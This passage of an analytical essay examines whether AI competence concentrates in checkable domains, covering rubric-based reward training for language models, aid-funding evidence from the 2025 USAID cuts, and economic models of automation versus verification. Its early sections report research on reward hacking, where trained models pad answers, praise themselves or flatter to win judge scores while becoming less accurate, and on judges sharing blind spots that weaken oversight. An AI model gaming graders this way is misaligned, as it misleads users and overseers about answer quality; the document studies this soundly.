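The answer with no dose scores the same as the correct one because it repeats the patient's blood values and interprets one of them, which makes up for the lost point. The long answer meets every criterion, but none of them covers what is wrong with it. If these three answers formed a group, only the long one would score above average, so the training update would make answers like it more likely.

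Even so, rubrics did better than the obvious alternatives. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7 |
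| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model can evidently write rubrics about as well as people can if it has a good answer to work from. The same method also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained models may partly have learned to write whatever GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

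Later experiments tried rubrics on other kinds of work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised a small model's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6. Two judge models working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. This is impressive for work usually considered hard to check, although no human readers took part. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combined rubrics with small programs that check countable instructions. Such a program would have caught the overlong papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

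The comparisons with human judges are more modest. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked three leading models against medical and scientific experts on individual criteria. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement, about as well as human graders agree with one another. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), people compared 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which model had written each one. The new model was preferred overall, but it won no more than 12 of the pairs. Its rival had also learned from rubrics, so the comparison shows only that some rubrics are better than others.

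### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with two different judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, while a more expensive judge agreed on 92 percent of both. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly satisfied criteria, according to the training judge, that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the more expensive judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

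A strong judge therefore solves much of this problem, but not the one in the last column of the bicarbonate table. The three panel models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. After training, the model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

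Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the content of the rubrics, in which criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90 percent of the weight. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention, but very hard to list all the ways it could mislead someone. *Rubrics as Rewards* had already encountered this problem, since removing its criteria about mistakes left the HealthBench score at 37.2 percent. Its explanation is that writing good criteria about mistakes requires anticipating the model's most important failures.

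*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the marks. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and used a judge model to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to go to hospital.

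| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a test before training, just naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

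Grouping makes it harder for an answer to make up for an important omission. In the bicarbonate example, suppose the first group contains the dose, the reason for a partial dose and the warning about speed, the second contains the formula and arithmetic, and the third contains the patient's values and their interpretation. The score for the answer with no dose then drops from 0.81 to 0.51, while the short, correct answer stays at 0.81. But the long, poor answer still gets full marks unless someone adds a condition that rules out its faults. Even the best version in the table still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness.

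Training the same model to imitate a set of example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model. *Rubrics as Rewards*, however, found that imitation was the weakest method, so the results probably depend heavily on which answers the model imitates. Where good examples exist, training on them may work better than rewarding a crude score.

Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper leaves open why writing improved. Perhaps a story gives the model fewer chances to earn credit by adding unnecessary facts.

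Model judges are known to favor long answers, and the medical model's answers became four times as long. But length seems to be mostly a symptom, because answers that were 42 percent shorter were barely more appropriate. Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model was trained on expert-written criteria for following instructions, and its score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter.

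Judges also sometimes reward answers for praising themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "self-certification" as a bias, along with favoring flattery. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found high scores going to answers that merely claimed to be correct, and changed the judge's instructions to require quotes of supporting text. In one of its runs, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41 percent of cases, so the rubric no longer distinguished them.

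Most of this evidence comes from one model's judgments differing from another's, so the second model could be the one that is wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that the trend is still informative because a constant bias toward high scores would not make a judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall.

### Grading written proofs

Mathematical proofs show how far grading can go when work takes a lot of effort to check but experts usually agree. A grader can check a numerical answer against a key, but has to understand the subject and read every line to check a proof. The problem already states the conclusion, so the grader must judge whether the argument reaches it.

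One way to score a proof is to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to reward individual steps, whereas other recent work used it to judge whole proofs. Lean can check the logic, but mathematicians mostly write in ordinary prose, and a translation into Lean can misstate the theorem.

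Developers can also train a model to grade the prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are small errors or gaps, and 0 if it contains a fatal mistake. This is a rubric too, but a short one about whether the argument works, so a model can't earn extra credit by mentioning more theorems.

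Someone still has to check the verifier. To choose a grader, *QED-Nano* (2026) used 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. For a second test, closer to its own training problems, it treated the grades of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as correct after finding that they generally matched human judgement.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce training data for a prose verifier. It labels a written proof correct if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. This removes most of the need for human graders, but the reviewing model can still make mistakes. On its benchmark, all four reference runs mislabelled the same 26 proofs, so a majority vote would also have got them wrong.

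### Judges that make the same mistakes

The natural way to improve a judge is to use several, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

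$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 4.6, and adding more could never raise the number above 4.8. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

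More capable judges may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

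Errors that judges share matter more in training than in ordinary grading. A teacher's blind spot affects whichever essays happen to fall into it, but a model in training makes many attempts, and the updates favour whatever the judges overrate. A panel can stop the model from exploiting one judge's quirk, but not a mistake that every judge makes. This also limits the evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues, who acknowledge that their panel may share blind spots with the judges it was checking.

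### What better grading does to the forecast

The claim that AI competence concentrates in checkable domains is weaker if it refers to a fixed list of domains, such as mathematics and code. Proofs, medical questions and some kinds of writing now have scores that a model can train on. The judge in the *Autorubric* experiment cost about $12 for 50 training steps, so a developer could afford a grader even for work that few customers pay for, though someone would still have to supply good reference answers.

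Better models also make more work checkable. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models from a three-year period the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models got almost nothing right that a check could have scored, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. A finer measure showed steady improvement, although later models appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. Some tasks that look uncheckable today may therefore only be too difficult for current models.

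But a rubric can also shift the imbalance to different parts of the same task. The medical models improved at completeness, which the rubric listed, but got worse at accuracy and relevance, which it mostly left out. If developers rely on such scores, medicine will count as a checkable domain while models remain weak at the judgement patients need. The claim about concentration would still be true, but more for parts of jobs than for whole fields.

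Better grading can do a lot for work that takes a lot of effort to check, and waiting can help with forecasts and other work that produces many delayed results. Neither helps much when the goal is unclear, the test is dangerous, a decision happens only once, or people and models share the same wrong idea of what is good. Christiano's example of helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice has several of these problems. A rubric could require the answer to describe both candidates fairly, cite sources and ask about Bob's priorities. An answer could do all of that and still steer him towards Alice through the order and emphasis of its facts, and the judge might find it as convincing as Bob does.

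## How competence in checkable domains becomes influence

AI could do well on checkable work without taking money or decisions away from anything else. The forecast also requires influence to move towards the fields where AI is strong, and hard-to-check goals to then lose out. Foreign aid offers a test of both steps. Supporters of measurable programmes had two decades to turn good results into budgets and authority, and in early 2025 the American government cancelled most of its aid awards within a few months.

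### What evidence won in aid

Some of the people who ran the trials gained authority. In November 2022 USAID hired Dean Karlan, the economist who founded Innovations for Poverty Action, to lead its first Office of the Chief Economist, which had more than 30 staff, according to NPR (2025). In Northwestern University's *Soft power and the future of US foreign aid* (2025), Karlan says his team reviewed the evidence on a type of programme and then helped USAID staff use that evidence in their requests for bids, some of which asked for a specific intervention because it was cost-effective. He says this moved $1.7 billion towards more effective programmes, about 40 times what the office cost.

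The $1.7 billion is a lot for a small office, but it is less than 4 percent of the roughly $44 billion in USAID commitments that the Center for Global Development counts for fiscal 2024 and the recorded part of 2025. USAID also had a fund, Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), that chose projects based on evidence of effectiveness. It invested $118 million over eight years, or about $15 million a year, according to Results for America's *USAID 2020 Federal Standard of Excellence* (2020).

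Large budgets went to programmes with countable results, which are not always the programmes that economists rate as the best value. The United States launched PEPFAR, its HIV/AIDS programme, in 2003. The Bush Center, which has an interest in praising the programme, says it had legal targets of 2 million people on treatment, 7 million infections prevented and 10 million people in care, with progress reports every six months. Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the costs of cost-benefit analysis* describes a World Bank review that rated HIV drugs "moderately cost-effective" where patients took them reliably and poor value where they often didn't. PEPFAR had excellent numbers, but it grew against the advice of many economists. Years later, many still thought it should have put prevention ahead of treatment.

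### Did evidence protect programmes in 2025?

The Trump administration paused foreign aid, then announced that it was ending about 83 percent of USAID's awards. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) puts the immediate cut at around $13 billion. Nearly all of the agency's 10,000 staff lost their jobs, and the State Department took on only about 700. According to Fortune (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called USAID corrupt, costly and ineffective. If ineffectiveness had been the reason for the cuts, programmes with strong evidence that they worked should have survived.

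The Center for Global Development compared leaked lists of cancelled and retained awards with recent spending. The lists were probably incomplete and the Center has since updated its figures, so the ranges matter as much as the central estimates:

| Sector | Estimated cut (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic support | 7 | 6–30 |
| Humanitarian protection and relief | 10 | 9–20 |
| HIV/AIDS | 21 | 19–27 |
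| Malaria | 29 | 19–52 |
| Tuberculosis | 57 | 46–65 |
| Rule of law and human rights | 87 | 66–90 |
| Agriculture | 88 | 72–90 |
| Maternal and child health | 88 | 73–90 |
| Good governance | 96 | 58–97 |
| Basic education | 98 | 33–99 |
| **All sectors** | **34** | **24–53** |

HIV and malaria programmes fared much better than governance programmes, as measurability bias would predict. But basic education fared at least as badly as governance, although researchers have evaluated education far more often. Maternal and child health lost nearly everything despite a long record of trials. Macroeconomic support, which is very hard to test with a control group, lost the least.

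Later spending data are similarly mixed. Kenny and Collinson report that tuberculosis and malaria were the only sectors in which USAID's commitments rose in fiscal 2025, while those for good governance, civil society, agriculture and water fell by more than two-thirds. New commitments from the two main humanitarian accounts fell from $13.5 billion to $5.4 billion, although humanitarian aid had looked safe in the early lists.

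Evidence protected individual programmes less reliably than the sector figures suggest. The Center for Global Development's *These USAID Awards Were Saving Lives. Reverse the Cuts or Reissue Them* finds that officials cut lifesaving programmes "considerably less" than the rest, but lists twelve large lifesaving awards that they cancelled. Two of these paid to treat neglected tropical diseases, where each USAID dollar brought in $26 of donated drugs. *The USAID awards the Trump administration killed — and kept* (Miolene, Jerving and Saldinger, 2025) reports that the administration ended funding for Gavi, which buys vaccines for millions of children, but kept an award to the Global Fund. In food and agriculture, the administration mostly spared donations of American-grown food and ended most research programmes at American universities, according to Devex's *Which USAID-funded food and agriculture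 programs were cut*.

Award size may explain some of this. By the Center for Global Development's count, cancelled awards averaged about $9 million and retained ones about $78 million. Keeping larger awards would favour HIV and malaria, where a few large contracts supply medicines to many countries. The size difference also explains how officials ended more than four-fifths of the awards but only about a third of the spending.

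PEPFAR is the strongest case for the claim that evidence protects aid programmes. According to Godbole's *Analyzing USAID Program Disruptions*, about 65 percent of USAID's PEPFAR awards were on the reported list of terminations, but they made up only 24 percent of planned funding. The Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR* (2026) argues that outcome data helped the programme survive, and that such data are a powerful justification for aid. This is plausible, but PEPFAR was also a Republican president's best-known aid programme. The administration also said it wanted to keep lifesaving aid, and that aim favours programmes whose results can be counted in deaths averted, whether or not officials looked at the data.

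USAID's measurement work had little protection. Karlan left in February 2025, and Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid* describes him as forced out. DIV closed too, although Fortune reports that it had won support from both parties, partly because of its high returns. Its former leaders raised $20 million in emergency funding and then another $28 million from private donors, according to The DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions*. Another small team of former USAID staff used cost-effectiveness estimates to direct donors to cancelled programmes. Strong evidence therefore helped raise money from philanthropists who cared about it, but the $48 million replaced less than half a percent of the $13 billion cut. USAID's health statistics system was also lost, and Natsios warns in Truthout's *Global Health Workers Describe Impact* (2026) that this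 will make it harder to notice new diseases.

The debate over the damage from the USAID cuts also favoured work whose results can be counted. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in spending may have caused between 500,000 and 1 million deaths. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a court reform that stopped halfway, so governance programmes lacked the most persuasive kind of evidence when people argued over what to restore.

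The aid record therefore supports the second claim only weakly. Countable results helped some programmes win money and perhaps keep it, but political decisions could override that advantage in a few weeks. The record supports the third claim better, since governance and civil society programmes lost nearly all their American funding. However, an administration that disliked such programmes would have cut them even if they had been easy to measure.

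### From a good score to a delegated decision

Influence could reach AI systems by a different route. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) starts from Christiano's forecast that machine learning will widen the advantage of easily measured goals. Clarke was trying to work out how such a world could become permanent, and uses policing as an example.

Suppose a police department wants a safer and fairer city. It has records of reported crimes, so software can be trained to predict where people will report them. The department buys the software because it costs less than hiring staff to think about where patrols are needed. At first a sergeant treats the predictions as advice, but after a year of good figures the department sets its patrol schedule by them. By then the department is in practice pursuing fewer reported crimes instead of a safer and fairer city, because the software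 can optimize only for a goal that someone has turned into a number.

This can happen even if no one prefers the number to the goal. A police chief who notices that the software treats some neighbourhoods unfairly could switch it off, but reported crime might then rise and damage the chief's career. Clarke calls this a collective action problem, because any department or company that gives up the tool on its own falls behind the rest. Those who profit can also resist regulation. According to Clarke, Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when it faced new rules on data and misinformation.

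Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the policing example, replying that the software might be worth having despite some bias if it reduced crime at lower cost, since human officers are biased too. Clarke agreed, but added that using an algorithm in one case may make it harder to remove later and set a precedent for others. This makes the forecast harder to test, because the early stages of a good outcome and a bad one would look much the same, with every number people track improving.

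### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this worry into an economic model. It is a model and not a measurement, and its equations show what follows from certain assumptions. Each task has a cost to automate, $c_A$, and a cost to verify, $c_H$:

$$c_A = \frac{\mathcal{H}}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H = w\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S_{nm}}$$

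$\mathcal{H}$ is how complicated the task is to measure. Automation gets cheaper with more computing power, $K_C$, more public knowledge, $A$, and more private knowledge, $K_{IP}$. The cost of checking rises with the expert's wage, $w$, and with the time it takes to learn whether the work was good, $t_{fb}$, and falls with the expert's experience, $S_{nm}$.

The time it takes to discover a mistake matters because someone is responsible for it until then. A compiler finds some errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experienced people can often tell sooner, but they charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice and charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50 percent more.

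Firms automate a task when automation costs less than human labour, and they can afford to check the work when checking costs less than a budget, $B$. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The table uses invented costs and assumes that a person would do each task for $50 and that the checking budget is $100.

| Zone | Example | Cost to automate | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Sorting expense claims | $1 | $2 |
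| Runaway risk | Writing a ten-year investment plan | $5 | $10,000 |
| Human artisan | Mending a leaking pipe | $500 | $5 |
| Pure tacit | Settling a feud between colleagues | $500 | $2,000 |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because a machine can produce the investment plan for almost nothing, but the client can't afford to find out whether it is any good. This extends the forecast about checkable domains to work where AI is cheap to use and competent at a proxy, but nobody can afford to check the result they wanted. METR's pull requests were a mild example, since tests could score them in seconds but only maintainers could say whether the code was acceptable.

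Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. They argue that it will widen, because computing power grows quickly and human experience doesn't. But the gap is a crude measure of danger. If machines can cheaply do 50 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, the gap is zero whether these are the same tasks, in which case people can check everything the machines do, or different ones, in which case they can check none of it.

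The model also comes close to assuming that the gap between what AI can automate and what humans can check will widen. In its core version, the cost of automating a task is inversely proportional to computing power, so enough computing power eventually automates every task. Human ability to check does not grow with computing power in the same way. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, but expect the two systems to share blind spots, as the model judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did. A better grader would therefore weaken their conclusion, but whether developers can build one is an open question.

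They also expect human checking to get worse. People learn to judge work by doing it, so the model makes experience depend on hours of routine work and practice:

$$S_{nm}^{*} = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

$T_m$ is time spent on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent on deliberate practice, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. If people do no deliberate practice and AI takes half of their routine work, their experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Any deliberate practice makes the loss smaller. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others. The drop occurred mainly where firms used AI to replace work rather than assist it. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson,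 Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent. These findings support the first step in the argument, but they don't show whether those workers will be worse judges in ten years.

The model's worst outcome is the "hollow economy", in which measured output soars but usefulness doesn't. It arises because firms have good reason to use work they can't check, since they keep the savings and much of any damage falls on others. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini compares the hidden risk with the 2010 flash crash, when complex automated trading systems failed in ways that people didn't fully understand.

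Some of the hollowness comes from how the model counts unverified work. Suppose people can verify 40 percent of the work that AI agents do, and 90 percent of all the agents' work matches what people want. The model treats the 6 percent that is unverified and misaligned as harmful. It also gives no production value to the 54 percent that is good but unverified, even though correct code is still useful to a company that releases it without review. The hollow economy is a reasonable warning about the 6 percent, but the model overstates how much output would be empty.

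### What people use AI for, and what it does to their work

Catalini and colleagues say that adoption began with chat, images and short pieces of code, where people could check results in seconds. This fits the forecast only partly. Anyone can see whether an image looks right, and a programmer can run a short program. But a person can read a chatbot's answer in seconds, while finding out whether it is true may take an afternoon. Chat spread quickly anyway, so people need only a quick impression, not a reliable check, to start using something.

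Adoption also lags well behind ability. Catalini and colleagues cite the "Iceberg Index" of Chopra and colleagues (2025), in which skills that AI overlaps with account for 11.7 percent of American wages, but skills where the researchers could see AI in use account for only 2.2 percent. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) found that most of the work exposed to language models needs extra software or organizational changes first. Good scores therefore lead to influence slowly, at least in firms that have to reorganize to use AI.

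Some workers use AI without telling anyone. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls them "secret cyborgs". They use it to raise the output their managers count, while the careful checking they might have done rarely appears in performance figures. This is the multitask problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which bonuses for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. AI probably shifts effort more than a bonus does, because it makes countable work so much easier.

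Research suggests that output can grow and become narrower at the same time. In an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025), which Catalini and colleagues also describe, AI help raised output per worker by 50 percent and improved the quality of the text, but the teams' work became much more alike. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI tools produced more while the range of topics under study narrowed. A scientist can benefit from moving to a question with plenty of data even if the field would learn more from a different one. Researchers who choose AI tools may have favoured such questions already, so the tools may not have caused all of the narrowing.

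### Persuasion has a score

Checkable domains include persuasion as well as mathematics and code, which seem safe because they are useful and people can catch mistakes in them. An experimenter can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, or by counting how much money they give. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

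Helping someone find the truth is much harder to score than persuading them, because most questions that matter to a voter have no known answer. Christiano's contrast between persuading Bob and helping him decide therefore now applies to the present as well as the future.

A coding model gains influence when somebody decides to rely on it, but a persuasive model can also change people's decisions directly, including decisions about whether to rely on AI. The findings come from a preprint and from particular tasks, and it is easier to get someone to donate to charity than to change their political allegiance. Even so, persuasion is already a case in which skill in a checkable domain could work against a goal that is hard to check.

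### Safety research as a test case

AI safety research includes both kinds of work, so it gives an early look at how automation might change a field. Results on some of its problems can be scored. In one such problem, a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The researchers know the right answers but withhold them from the weak model, so they can measure how well the strong model does after training. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that beat human experts at this problem.

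The score measures success in an experiment that stands in for the situation that worries us, where nobody knows the answers and so nothing can be scored. Deciding whether success in the experiment tells us much about that situation is conceptual work, and Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research explains why people find such work hard to grade. So the agents will probably do the scored experiments first, faster and more cheaply than people, while people will keep the job of deciding which experiments are worth doing for longer.

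Agents that run scored experiments could shift influence within the field without anyone intending it. A laboratory that can run a thousand of these experiments a week will have a lot to publish, and a chart of rising scores is easier to present to a board of directors than an argument that the score measures the wrong thing. Funders who want progress may then pay for more of the work agents can do. But if agents produce thousands of results that hardly anyone can interpret, people who can interpret them well would become very valuable.

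### When hard-to-check work becomes the bottleneck

The best argument against the forecast uses the same reasoning. Most useful products need both checkable and hard-to-check work. Software, for instance, needs code, but it also needs someone to decide what it should do and whether it is good enough to release. If AI makes code nearly free, companies will want much more of it, and each new program will need those decisions. The people who can make them would be as scarce as before, so AI's skill at checkable work would raise their pay and let them demand more influence.

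Catalini and colleagues largely agree. They expect the price of measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, however much prestige or training the work used to require, while the gains go to people who do unmeasured work or accept liability for what machines produce. They also cite Jones and Tonetti (2026), who model production as a chain in which automation brings explosive growth only after every weak link is gone. Acemoglu (2025) predicts modest gains, citing the difficulty of hard-to-check tasks. His estimate of AI's effect on American productivity over ten years falls from 0.66 percent to below 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

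The newest evidence from programming fits this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Something between writing code and releasing a product held the work back, likely review or design. But coding activity is only a proxy for progress on a product, and agents may produce more code for the same result. The weak downloads also suggest that users don't have time for many more programs. The study doesn't show that reviewers or designers gained pay or authority.

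Whether they will depends on how easily companies can replace hard-to-check work with checkable work. Catalini and colleagues combine the two in a standard formula:

$$L_E = L_{nm}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_m^{\,\alpha}$$

$L_{nm}$ is the capacity for unmeasured work, $L_m$ is the capacity for measured work, and $\alpha$ is the weight on measured work. This formula fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers swap one kind of work for the other, at 1. Each kind's share of total earnings therefore stays the same, whatever happens to AI. The table shows the results of a more general version when measured work becomes ten times as abundant and unmeasured work doesn't change. The calculation is for the case where the two start out equal and hourly pay equals what the last hour of work adds.

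| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Pay for hard-to-check work | Its share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 91% |
| 1 (the paper's assumption) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 2 (easy to swap) | 4.3 times | 2.1 times | 24% |

People who do hard-to-check work earn more in every row, but in the last row three-quarters of the money goes to checkable work, and whoever controls that money may also control the decisions. Restrepo (2025), whose model Catalini and colleagues dispute, describes an extreme version in which machines can do every essential task. Total wages are then at least as high as before, but labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

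Being a bottleneck also gives reviewers power only if companies can't bypass them. A company whose reviewers can't keep up with its agents' work can hire more reviewers or stop reviewing. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms to stop unless the law makes them pay for the damage. If the missing junior loop is real, the remaining reviewers will be well paid but too few, which makes skipping review even more tempting.

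Aid shows what can happen when the people who need the hard-to-check work aren't the ones paying for it. If Natsios is right, weak ministries limited what clinics and schools could achieve, so cheap vaccines and quickly built schools should have made institution building more valuable. It may well have become more valuable to Afghan parents, but they didn't set USAID's budget, so governance programmes gained no bargaining power from being the bottleneck.

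If the bottleneck effect dominates, we should see pay rise faster for people who review, design and take responsibility than for people who produce checkable work, and firms spend a growing share of their budgets on the first group. The gap between coding activity and releases should also last, or close because firms have hired more people with judgement. If the concentration effect dominates, we should see releases catch up with coding activity while people review a smaller share of the work, and firms increasingly describe their goals in terms their systems can score.

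Pay is a poor guide for work that has no customers, so the evidence would have to come from budgets. For example, an aid agency that uses AI to cut the cost of running clinics could spend the savings on courts and ministries. An AI laboratory that automates its experiments could hire more people to ask whether the experiments measure the right thing.

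## Who can look past the measure, and how quickly

An aid agency will spend its savings on courts, or an AI laboratory will pay people to question its experiments, only if somebody chooses to value work that no score rewards. An aid officer can do this by ignoring a misleading target, and a minister can do it by funding a programme that will never produce a number. A training update can't, because the reward is the only thing in the policy gradient that reflects how good an answer was. This seems to be the biggest difference between aid and AI, and a reason to expect measurability bias to be worse in AI than it was in aid. The size of the difference depends on whether a training update is the right thing to compare with a funder, and on how much aid benefited from discretion, the freedom to act on judgement where a measure is missing or misleading.

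### What discretion was worth in aid

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2014) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It collects the success ratings of more than 14,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 178 countries over 50 years. "Navigation by judgment" means letting field staff steer a project by what they see and hear locally, rather than by targets that headquarters can verify from a distance.

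Honig's argument depends on soft information, which a skilled person on the spot can pick up but can't prove to a superior. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018), the journal version of his study, describes a hypothetical youth training project that works closely with a minister. The minister is about to lose his job, and his successor will probably sideline anything associated with him. An adviser who senses this can start bringing career civil servants onto the project's steering committee, but not if she has to justify every step with verifiable data. If she can't act on the minister's troubles, she has little reason to learn about them.

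To test this, Honig built an index, running from 0 to 1, of how much discretion each agency's staff had. He used surveys that monitored the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement between donors and recipient governments on good practice. Three of the index's five parts measure how willing an agency is to give up control, based on whether it uses the recipient government's financial systems, uses its purchasing system, and avoids setting up separate units to run projects. The other two measure how secure the agency is at home, based on the share of its aid that recipients don't have to spend on the donor's own goods and how closely the aid it delivers matches the aid it forecast. None of the five parts directly measures whether a field officer can change a project, so Honig also asked 28 people with wide experience of donors to score the agencies on that. The correlation between the two measures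 was 0.71.

He measured how unpredictable a country was with the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 for the most stable countries to 25. The index begins in 1994, so his main estimate uses about 9,300 of the projects. With every agency's ratings on a common scale from 1 to 6, the estimate is

$$\text{change in rating per point of fragility} = -0.186 + 0.228 \times \text{autonomy}$$

The European Commission had the lowest autonomy score of the nine agencies, 0.564, and the formula predicts that its ratings fall by about 0.057 points for every point of fragility. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) had the highest score, 0.79, and a predicted fall of about 0.006. Between a country with a fragility of 7, such as Turkey, and one with a fragility of 17, such as Rwanda, the Commission's ratings would drop by 0.57 points and DFID's by 0.06. The Commission's drop is almost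 half the standard deviation of the ratings, which was 1.2.

Honig finds that when conditions get harder, project ratings fall less at agencies with more discretion. This doesn't show that DFID did better work than the Commission. Each agency grades by its own standards, and a 4 from one may be no better than a 3 from another, so Honig can only compare projects within the same agency.

He also ran the comparison separately for each agency. The table scales those results to a ten-point rise in fragility:

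| Agency | Autonomy | Change in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Global Fund | 0.60 | −0.47 |
| World Bank | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Asian Development Bank | 0.65 | −0.67 |
| Japan International Cooperation Agency | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| German Society for International Cooperation | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| German Development Bank | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 0.72 | −0.18 |
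| DFID | 0.79 | −0.02 |

The agencies fit the pattern less closely than the formula suggests. The Commission had the least autonomy, but five of the others lost more, and only DFID lost practically nothing. With nine agencies, one unusual agency can strongly affect the result. Honig reports that the main result holds when he leaves out any one of them, but agencies also differ in ways that no index of autonomy captures.

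Verifiability is distinct from fragility and matters more for the comparison with AI. *Choices, choices*, the International Growth Centre's review of Honig's 2018 book, quotes his definition of verifiability as the "tightness of the link between the best possible quantifiable output and project goals". The link is tight for a vaccine, because a delivered dose usually produces immunity, and loose for an anti-corruption campaign.

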